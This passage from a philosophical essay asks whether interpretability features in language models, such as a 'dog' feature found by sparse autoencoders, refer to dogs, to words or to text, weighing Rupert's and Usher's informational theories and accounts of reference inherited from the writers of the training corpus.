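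These measurements suit Usher's theory better than Rupert's. Usher bases content mainly on a thinker's present dispositions, which a saved network's responses show. Rupert counts what has happened to the thinker, and much of that happened during training, while the weights were changing. If the feature fired at 20% of the dog passages in the first third of training and at 90% of them afterwards, its rate over all of training would be about 0.67. To calculate this, researchers would have to run old checkpoints on the text from each stage and recognise the feature in each checkpoint.

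They also have to decide what counts as firing. A sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a network's activity from a long list of directions, learns by reducing the following quantity:

(difference between the activity and its reconstruction)² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The number λ sets how strongly training discourages the use of many features at once. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes some autoencoders that learn a threshold for each feature and ignore any activity below it. Others keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, so whether the dog feature fires depends partly on how strong the others are. If a stricter threshold left the feature firing at 500 dog passages and 5 others, its forward probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 and its backward probability would rise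 from 0.91 to 0.99. Neither Rupert nor Usher offers a rule for setting the threshold, and the choice could change the result of a close comparison.

### Labels and what they leave out

Interpretability researchers usually label a feature by collecting passages that activate it, often the ones that activate it most strongly, and asking a language model what they have in common. They then check whether another model can use the label to predict where the feature fires in new text. The first step resembles a backward probability, because researchers start from the feature's firing and look for what was present in the text. But they look mainly at strong firing, while the probabilities in the table count weak and strong firing alike.

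The label usually describes a stretch of text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, gives a judging model passages with the highest-activation words marked. It instructs the model to rely mainly on those words and not to reward a label that fits only the topic of the whole sentence.

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is a selection of activating examples. Testing the label on unseen passages gives better evidence. These should include passages that nearly fit the label but shouldn't activate the feature, such as passages about wolves for a dog feature.

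Activating examples also can't show what a feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this without labels in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it fires, so it is a forward probability. They sampled 10,000 features from a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They kept the 2,061 that were common enough to test and still fired on shortened versions of their examples. Most had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 features whose labels predicted their activity well (a score of at least 0.9), 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages and 23 on no more than a fifth.

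Poor imitation doesn't fully explain why some of the new passages failed to activate a feature. People compared 62 of these passages with real examples for the same feature and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples that the researchers had mixed in as a check.

On Rupert's and Usher's theories, only the order of the probabilities matters, so a feature with low sensitivity can still represent what its label describes. But low sensitivity is a reason to look for a narrower candidate. A feature labelled "dogs" that fires at 20% of dog passages might fire at 95% of passages about dogs' teeth, and Usher's first condition would then favour dogs' teeth. Tian and colleagues describe a known cause of such gaps, called *absorption*. Because training penalises active features, a general feature, such as one for mathematics, may not fire when a more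 specific one, such as one for algebra, does. If all 100 dog passages that our feature missed were about poodles, its rate for dogs other than poodles would be 1. Usher's first condition would then favour *dog other than a poodle* over *dog*, even if the gap came from the autoencoder's penalty and not from the network. Rupert's theory would not, because dogs other than poodles, like stereotypical tigers, are not a natural kind.

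Usher's second condition depends even more on the researchers' list of features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, re-examined 722 features that people had labelled in two language models and found that 82.1% shared a label with at least one other feature, and that 101 had the label "plural nouns". If ties don't count, at most one feature in each model can be the best sign of plural nouns, so at least 99 of the 101 would represent something else or nothing. Some of them probably respond to different sorts of plural noun, which the labels are too coarse to show. But the features come from 18 layers, and a network might well carry the same information through several layers, much as a person's visual and auditory states can represent the same path.

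The list may also leave out better candidates. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test in which researchers tried to control which language a model wrote in. Directions taken directly from the network's activity scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for directions based on an autoencoder, although the two methods used different layers. If the first kind of direction is also a candidate representation, comparing a feature only with others from the same autoencoder is not enough.

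The survey also reports that, in several settings, standard measures of how interpretable features are gave similar scores to trained networks and to networks with random weights. A random network could have a direction that fires reliably at the token "dog" and satisfies both of Usher's conditions before any training. Artiga and Sebastián object that informational theories specify what a representation represents without explaining what makes a state a representation. Almost every physical state carries information about its causes, so a high probability can't explain why a state is a representation. Dretske could require that learning recruit the feature for some use, but neither Rupert's nor Usher's conditions include this.

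### Six hundred real dogs and four hundred invented ones

So far the candidates for the feature's content have been kinds of text. Dogs themselves can be candidates only if they are among the feature's causes, and on Rupert's test of causation they can be. If a vet writes an accurate report about a dog, there would have been no report for the feature to fire at without the dog. Usher also requires causation, in addition to correlation, and a dog that prompted a report could meet that requirement.

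Suppose 600 of the 1,000 dog passages trace back to real dogs, writers or language models invented the other 400, and the feature fires on 90% of each group. The passage then screens off the dog, meaning that once we know the network has received a passage about dogs, learning that a real dog was behind it doesn't change the probability that the feature fires.

Dogs also prompt passages that are not about dogs. A man whose neighbour's dog kept him awake may write to a friend about how tired he is. Suppose that 100 of the other 9,000 passages were prompted by dogs in this way, and that the feature fires on one of them. Suppose also that 800 passages contain the word "dog", all of them dog passages, and that the feature fires on 780 of these.

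| Candidate | Passages | Feature fires | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage about dogs | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Real dog behind a passage about dogs | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Real dog behind any passage | 700 | 541 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Passage containing "dog" | 800 | 780 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

If we count every dog that prompted a passage, dogs have a forward probability of 0.77, compared with 0.90 for passages about dogs. If we count only dogs that prompted passages about dogs, the two probabilities are equal. But passages containing the word "dog" have the highest forward probability either way, so on Usher's first condition the feature can't represent dogs as long as kinds of text are candidates for what it represents.

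Removing the word from the list would leave dogs and passages about dogs tied. By Rupert's rule for ties, the feature would then refer to both, so firing on a story about an invented dog would not be a mistake, because the story is a passage about dogs.

The sensitivity test provides some evidence of screening off. A language model wrote all the new passages, and most features still had high sensitivity. Tian and colleagues illustrate the test with a feature for watermelons. No watermelon prompted any of the new passages, except remotely, in that the model had learned from people who had come across watermelons. Features can evidently fire reliably on such text without the object having prompted the particular passage they are processing.

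### What counts as meeting a dog?

The figure of 0.77 assumes that a network encounters a dog only when the dog prompts a passage. We could instead count every living dog. Suppose there are 500 million dogs, and 5 million of them have each prompted one passage in the corpus. If the feature fires on 90% of those passages, it fires for 4.5 million of the 500 million dogs, a rate of 0.009.

The order of the rates now depends on how much people write about each kind of animal. This matters more than a rate being near zero, because only the order determines what the feature refers to. Suppose there are 2,000 giant pandas, 1,000 of them have each prompted a passage, and the dog feature mistakenly fires at 5% of those passages. The rate for pandas is 50 out of 2,000, or 0.025. That is higher than the rate for dogs, because a panda is much more likely than a dog to have someone write about it, so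 on this way of counting the feature refers to pandas.

Rupert avoids this result because he counts only encounters that trigger some term. This excludes the dogs and pandas that nobody wrote about, leaving rates of 0.90 for dogs and 0.05 for pandas.

The order is now right, but the rate for dogs is just the rate for the passages they prompted. If the feature fires on 95% of dogs' passages in news reports and 80% of those in diaries, the rate for dogs is the average of the two, weighted by how many dogs each sort of passage involves. Once researchers know how the feature responds to each passage and which animal, if any, prompted it, they have nothing more to measure about dogs. They can get the feature's responses from the network's activity, but they would have to ask the writers which animal prompted each passage.

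Writers' mistakes would also affect the rate at which dogs activate a network's dog feature. If people often mistook dogs for foxes and wrote about foxes, that rate would fall even if the network handled every sentence perfectly. A child's rate falls when she herself mistakes a dog for a fox, but a network's rate depends on both the writers' accuracy and its own response to their words.

### Words as rivals to dogs

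Rupert could try to exclude text as a candidate by appealing to his restriction to natural kinds. He could reply that text, like the nursery question about pigs in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is not a natural kind, because picking it out requires mentioning its meaning.

That reply works for "passages about dogs" but less well for the text token "dog", which is just a sequence of characters. Being a sequence of characters wouldn't by itself make it a natural kind for Rupert, but text tokens also appear in useful generalisations. Ge and colleagues found that networks learn how often words and pairs of words occur before most of their later features form. This generalisation is about strings of characters and doesn't involve their meanings. The science of how networks learn could hardly manage without text tokens, which seems enough to make them natural kinds by Rupert's generous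 standard. If "dog" is a natural kind in this sense, the feature refers to the word, by 0.98 to 0.90.

If Rupert excludes words anyway, a "dog" feature may refer to dogs, but features that respond to grammar get strange contents. A feature labelled "plural nouns" would refer to whichever natural kind triggers it most reliably. That might be ants, since people seldom write about just one.

Rupert can reply that BT1, the principle that links reference to success rates, covers only natural-kind terms, and a feature for plural nouns is not one. This seems right, but a researcher would then have to separate the natural-kind terms from the other features before using success rates to find their referents. For people, Rupert cites evidence that children treat natural-kind terms differently from other terms by the age of four or five. For the earlier terms that BT1 covers, he assumes, as an idealisation,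 that natural-kind terms form a distinct class. A researcher who sorted features by their labels would be assuming the referents that the success rates were meant to identify. So the restriction makes dogs the referent of the dog feature only if we first exclude words as candidate referents and then classify the feature as one that ought to refer to an animal.

The restriction does less harm with features that fire at almost everything. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes autoencoders in which hundreds of features can be active at once, out of tens of thousands or more. Under Rupert's counting rule, a success for one term doesn't depend on how many others occur with it. A feature for the word "the" would therefore have a success rate close to 1 for dogs, foxes and gold alike. It would not refer to all of them, because his rule for ties also requires a clear gap between the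 success rates for the top kinds and the rest, and this feature has no such gap.

### One subject in several languages

A feature that fires at text about dogs in English, French and Indonesian is harder to dismiss as a detector for one word, because "dog", "chien" and "anjing" look quite different and the obvious thing that connects them is the animal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) note that some features are independent of language, but they look for language-specific ones. They compared how likely each feature is to fire in different languages and found many that respond mainly to one, most of them in the middle and later layers.

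A feature that fires in several languages might still be responding to something on the surface, such as a name or a borrowed word with the same spelling. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that a broad preference for certain languages, or similar directions for two languages, does not show that a feature draws the same distinction in both. Better tests use passages with matching content and write the same words in different scripts. Let us assume that our dog feature passes these tests. If the 1,000 dog passages include 500 in English, 300 in French and 200 in Indonesian, and it fires at 90% of each, the figures are as follows:

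| Candidate | Forward probability | Backward probability |
|---|---|---|
| English passage about dogs | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| French passage about dogs | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Indonesian passage about dogs | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Passage about dogs in any of the three | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Real dog behind a passage about dogs | 0.90 | 0.55 |

When the feature fires, a real dog is more likely to be behind the passage than the passage is to be in any particular language, but neither theory chooses between stimuli by these backward probabilities. The forward probability, that the feature fires given the stimulus, is the same for everything in the table, and it is lower for dogs if we include the man's letter about being tired.

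On Rupert's theory, what the feature refers to depends on whether words are natural kinds, and finding that it also fires at French does little to settle that. If "dog", "chien" and "anjing" are each a natural kind and trigger the feature about equally well, Rupert's rule for ties makes it refer to all three. This brings back the group "dog, chien or anjing", which he could otherwise exclude because what unites the words is their meaning. If words are not natural kinds, the feature could already have referred to dogs when it fired only at English.

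On Usher's theory, the evidence can at least rule out one content for the feature that works across languages. Suppose the network also has a feature that fires only at English passages about dogs. That feature will probably be a better sign of such passages, so by the second condition the general feature doesn't represent them. This supports the researchers' view that the general feature has a more general content. But the same condition may rule out too much. If the English feature fires at 400 dog passages and 2 others, the probability that a passage is about dogs, whatever its language, is 0.995 given that feature and only 0.91 given the general one. The general feature then fails to represent dog passages in general, just as the representation MAMMAL failed to represent mammals.

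Images would further strengthen the case that a feature is about dogs. A network that takes in pictures as well as text might have a feature that fires at the word "dog", the word "chien" and photographs of dogs. A photograph shares no spelling with either word, and the dog causes it without a writer in between, so the network's causal link to the dog is more like a child's. But if the feature fires just as reliably at a computer-generated picture that looks the same, the total input still screens off the dog. Usher's theory therefore doesn't support the claim that the feature is about dogs, and Rupert's supports it only if words and pictures don't count as natural kinds.

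This is weak evidence that networks are worse off than people, because the same calculation also ranks a child's retinal patterns above the dogs she sees. When a feature responds to pictures and to text in several languages, we need to explain why such different inputs activate it, and a good explanation would probably mention dogs. People in Paris and Jakarta write similar things about dogs because they live with similar animals. But Rupert and Usher's probabilities measure how reliably each candidate occurs with the feature, not how well it explains this pattern.

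## Can a network inherit reference from the writers of its corpus?

People in Paris and Jakarta know dogs, so their words refer to dogs before any network processes them. A network's text and the patterns on a child's retina both lie between the learner and the dog, but the sentence "The dog ate some grapes" is about a dog, while a retinal pattern has no content of its own. So far, the text has counted only as a proximal cause, competing with the dog as a candidate for what the network represents. Perhaps it can also pass its reference on to the network.

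Suppose that a vet treats a dog that has eaten grapes and writes a report, which ends up in a training corpus. Training makes the report's text tokens more probable and slightly strengthens a feature that fires at text about dogs:

dog → vet's belief → report → feature

A learning-history theory could count the dog as a cause in training in two ways. It could treat the vet as part of the channel, like the light between a dog and an eye, in which case the dog and the report are both candidates for the feature's content. Or it could say that the feature inherits the reference of the vet's words. Inheritance need not break the ban on intentions if the theorist first explains the vet's belief in non-semantic terms and then describes the relation that passes on its content in non-semantic terms too.

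Some arguments for inheritance concern the words a model writes, and others concern the features inside it. The difference matters because a machine can produce words that refer to a dog even if nothing inside the machine refers to one. A photocopier does this when it copies a report about a dog.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss only whether the models' words refer. They compare two inscriptions of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants crossing some sand happen to trace one of them, and Luke, a logic student, sends the other as a text message. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result, but it is still about Peano. Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake, so his belief fits Gödel better. His word refers to Peano because he, unlike the ants, belongs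 to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

This is Kripke's account of names, which also influenced Prinz. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if they point at an elm and call it a beech. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model need not have experience with dogs for its words to refer to them. Its inputs are strings of symbols, but these strings have histories that connect them to dogs. Whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses them, which they do not claim to settle.

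The main obstacle is that a speaker may have to intend to use a word as her community does. Mandelkern and Linzen deny that she must think explicitly about reference, since children refer to things without doing so. They find it more plausible that she needs an implicit intention, and leave open whether models can have one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye 2025) argues that literal meaning requires certain intentions that models cannot plausibly have, and that the externalist's appeal to deference does not avoid this problem.

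Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is a screen that displays text and sends messages he composes by thought. Eventually he writes things like "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably accept that he refers to Peano. The case shows that someone isolated from Peano can still refer to him, but it doesn't show that a network belongs to the community, because we imagine Izzy as a person who wants to get out, and such a person can also intend to use words as his correspondents do.

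In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) offer an account of how models' words can refer without the models having intentions. If a page from a biography of Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the copies refer to Shakespeare even though nobody meant to make them. Lederman and Mahowald call this *derivative* reference. The biographer's original words have *basic* reference, which only something with beliefs, desires and intentions can produce.

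Language models often write new sentences, so copying cannot fully explain how their output refers. A program that picked single words at random from a corpus would produce copies of "Shakespeare" that refer to him. But if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the result would not be a meaningful sentence, because only luck put the words together. A program that swapped the names in existing sentences might instead produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". That sentence is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original.

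Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a language model has to preserve *intelligibility* and not just grammar, since some grammatical sentences mean nothing. Their rough test is to ask what a model would write if it were trained on a different corpus. Models trained on intelligible text write intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would presumably write gibberish. Intelligibility is a semantic property, so Dretske or Rupert could not use this test to explain content in the first place. Lederman and Mahowald can use it because they take the reference of human writing for granted.

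Lederman and Mahowald then describe a problem for their own account. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed when the Terror ended. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had used it for him before, so the model had no earlier use to copy. Lederman and Mahowald call this *novel reference*.

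Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name, "Marion Starlight", could get its reference from the people who gave feedback in training, the developers, the writer of the prompt, or the reader, and they find problems with each. For instance, if a random process had generated the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no writer would have intended it to. It would be simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat novel reference as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

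A less ambitious explanation appeals to the network's features. Suppose the network has a feature for Robespierre that helped select what the model wrote about Marion Starlight, so that with the feature switched off, the model would have written different facts. The name "Marion Starlight" could then refer to whatever the feature refers to. This explains novel reference without full-blown intentions, and it doesn't extend to a photocopier, which has no such feature. But it assumes that the feature refers to Robespierre rather than to a kind of text, so it depends on a theory of content for features.

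### From words to features

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in the opposite direction from the photocopier case. On their view, a network's internal states can refer to things, and its words refer because those states help to produce them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also makes its main claim about internal activity and not about text. (A different route, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explores, appeals to similarities between the structure of a network's states and the structure of the world.)

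In the version of their paper published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet, because they see a network as "an additional link" in the chain of social transmission. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it, and a network likewise gets its information from people. They acknowledge that a network, unlike a person, depends completely on such chains. Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), agrees that such indirect links are common in human life. He thinks the second condition is harder to meet, because the functions that training produces must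 concern the world and not just language.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the second condition concerns preference tuning. In their simplest example, judges prefer one answer to another solely for its factual accuracy, so internal states that carry information about the facts persist because they carry it. Grindrod objects that preference tuning is not what makes models impressive, and that it would be odd if such a relatively marginal procedure determined whether a model has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether its states have content, since simple animals can have states with content and an impressive machine might have none.

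This reply seems right, though it implies that two networks with the same weights can differ in content. They imagine a network that goes through pretraining alone and, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as one that has also gone through preference tuning. Any states that owe their content to the tuning have that content in the tuned network but not in its double. Anyone who denies that Swampman has beliefs should be willing to accept this.

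Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves from records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activity that encoded whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they altered the activity to encode a different owner for one piece, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training selected for tracking the board because it was a more efficient way to predict moves than memorising sequences.

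Othello-GPT differs from the vet's report because the list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position. If somebody made up the moves at a desk and never touched a board, the position would be the same, and the network would be right about it. A report that a dog ate some grapes doesn't determine whether a dog did. Othello-GPT supports the view that next-token prediction can produce states about things the text determines, including things it never mentions. This support doesn't extend to states about dogs, because the text doesn't determine the facts about them.

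### Borrowing from raters

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, appeals to the history of selection to argue against this view. It argues that the features of a pretrained network represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

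An example illustrates the second claim. Many people wrongly believe that dogs see only in black and white. Suppose that raters who believe this judge a network's answers to 100 questions about dogs, and that they are wrong about this question and 9 others. They would approve 90 of the answers if the network matched the facts, and all 100 if it matched their beliefs. Once we know what the raters believe, the facts about dogs make no further difference to the reward, so the beliefs screen off the dogs from the reward.

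Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the raters in their example are supposed to reward accuracy, so the network fails when it repeats a rater's mistake. But if the rewards follow the raters' beliefs, something else must make accuracy the standard, and the obvious candidate is the raters' intention to reward true answers. Dretske faced the same difficulty with the father who taught the girl "robin". A defender of inheritance can cite the raters' intentions once a theory has explained their content, but a theory of basic content can't presuppose them.

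The critics' argument may also prove too much. If a tuned network represents its raters' beliefs about dogs, then by the same reasoning a person who has only heard about uranium represents her teachers' beliefs about uranium. Yet she can be wrong about uranium even when she repeats exactly what her teachers think. So being corrected on the basis of someone's beliefs is not enough to make a learner represent those beliefs. The critics need to find some further difference between the person and the network.

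Cojocariu (2026) proposes in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that a network borrows its connection to the world from the people who rate its output. Natural selection shapes a frog's fly detector, and a frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that has the detector also suffers from its mistakes. A network instead learns from text, gets its standards from raters, and succeeds by producing acceptable language. The raters know the world, but they give the network only a score.

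Cojocariu adds that a remote cause of a state differs from something the state responds to now. If the fly leaves, the frog's detector stops firing. He imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. The settlers soon associate "outside" with a deadly near-vacuum, and their use of the word changes. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until its developers train it on text from Mars.

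The Mars case is evidence against theories based on present responses, but a historical theory can explain it. John could still think about crocodiles after he went blind, and a historical theory likewise allows the model's word "outside" to keep the content it acquired on Earth. This would explain why the suggestion is such bad advice, since if the word had no content, the suggestion would not be advice at all. Reference in general does not require present contact either, since Luke can refer to Peano, who died in 1932, even though no state of Luke's responds to him.

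Cojocariu can reply that Luke's case depends on his contact with other things. A child meets cats before she learns the word "cat", and Cojocariu argues that this order cannot be reversed, because a word has to connect with existing experience. On this view, someone can inherit reference to Peano only if they have had direct contact with some things themselves. This is a more plausible difference between the person and the network than the length of the causal chain. But it needs an argument, and part of Cojocariu's argument is that a basic connection to the world is a matter of experience and has no content. Dretske, Prinz, Rupert and Usher could not accept that part, since each tries to explain how basic states get their content.

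His objection would also not apply to every network. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, movements and the results of actions. Some of these systems' states may persist in training because they help bring about certain results in the world. The standard of success for such systems depends less on what a rater thinks of a sentence, even if people still choose the tasks.

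### What the four theories allow

Prinz comes closest to allowing inheritance directly, because on his account a deferential concept such as jade can refer to what other people have encountered. If a network deferred to a community, its dog feature could refer to dogs even if no dog caused the feature to form. Prinz would then not need to find a single training batch that caused it.

He would still have to define deference without mentioning intentions. He could define it as a disposition to change how one applies a concept when experts object. During training, however, the weights change to fit the next token, regardless of whether its writer was knowledgeable or honest. After training, the weights are fixed, and any change happens within a conversation. A model that changed its usage whenever a user objected would be deferring to users, few of whom are experts. The disposition therefore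 connects the network to experts only if developers train the network to respond to experts' objections in particular.

Rupert relies on intentions to explain inherited reference, and his main principle, BT1, does not cover them. To intend its dog feature to refer to whatever writers call "dog", a network would already need terms for writers and for the word "dog", and BT1 would have to explain what the network's most basic terms refer to.

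On Rupert's theory, a text-only network could plausibly have a term for a word, since features respond to words very reliably. A term for writers is harder to explain. People wrote nearly every passage in the corpus (leaving aside synthetic text), so they help cause nearly every firing of every feature, much as the heart helps cause every token in a human thinker. If a feature fires on 2% of passages, people's success rate for it is about 0.02. That is just the feature's average rate across the corpus, and some other natural kind will almost certainly have a higher one. So the network could hardly have a basic term for the people whose reference it is supposed to inherit.

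Dretske's 1981 theory includes a principle, the xerox principle, that seems to fit the chain through writers, but it requires certainty at every link. If the vet's report makes it certain that a dog ate grapes, and the feature's firing makes the report certain, then the feature's firing carries the information that a dog ate grapes.

But this principle applies to information, not reference. The sentence that Luke read was false, so it could not carry the information that Peano proved the theorem, but it still gave Luke a word for Peano. On Dretske's theory, information about an event is lost at the first writer who lies about it or makes it up, whereas on Kripke's account a name can keep its reference through any number of false sentences. So Dretske's theory gives a network no way to acquire a concept of dogs from fiction, although a child who has heard only stories about dragons can wonder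 whether dragons exist.

Even a perfect chain would not make the dog the feature's content, because the feature would also carry information about the report. Dretske would have to choose between the dog and the report, as he did between the dog and the retinal pattern.

Usher's theory does not provide for inherited reference. The vet's belief is another cause of the feature, and the text screens off that belief just as it screens off the dog. The fact that the text already refers to dogs does not affect any of the probabilities Usher compares.

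### Whose history fixes inherited content?

Suppose that Earth and Twin Earth produce exactly the same corpus, and that developers on both planets train a network on it from the same random weights. Every step of training is the same, and so are the finished networks. If reference passes from writers to networks, one network's "water" feature refers to H₂O and the other's refers to XYZ. The history of the writers' word explains this difference, because the text, considered as a string of symbols, and everything that happened inside the networks are the same on both planets.

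Ana and her twin also had the same experiences but think about different things. But the water in Ana's glass would have made that difference even if nobody else had ever thought about water. The "water" feature depends on people who already had thoughts about water, so its content is inherited in a way that Ana's is not, although both depend on facts outside the learner.

Learning from text does not always involve inheriting reference. Suppose a network trains on the output of thousands of rain gauges that automatically print the depth of rain every hour. Rain causes the numbers, and the gauges have no thoughts for the network to inherit. If a feature comes to track heavy rain, the four theories can treat its history much as they treat a child's, although they must still explain why the feature is about rain and not about printed numbers. Cojocariu's objection that a network learns only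 from the language of people who know the world doesn't apply here. A general corpus contains some text like this, but people wrote nearly all of its text about dogs.

Even where there is a writer, a theory of inheritance has to specify which word a feature inherits its reference from. Spelling connects a word in a model's output with earlier uses, but a feature has no spelling. A feature that fires at text about dogs will probably also fire at some passages containing "pet", "leash" or "chien". We can match it with "dog" because it fires more reliably at that word, which is the sort of comparison Rupert and Usher make. The network's own history, or its present responses, would then determine the word, and the community's history would determine what the word refers to.

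This arrangement would let a feature be wrong by the community's standards. Suppose a feature responds most reliably to "dog", but also fires on stories about tame foxes and doesn't fire on reports about feral dogs. If it inherits the reference of "dog", it is mistaken about the foxes and misses the feral dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks' contents may instead be partly alien, because training need not divide the world as people do. If training alone fixes what the feature is about, its content may be something like *tame canid*, in which case it is right about both the foxes and the feral dogs.
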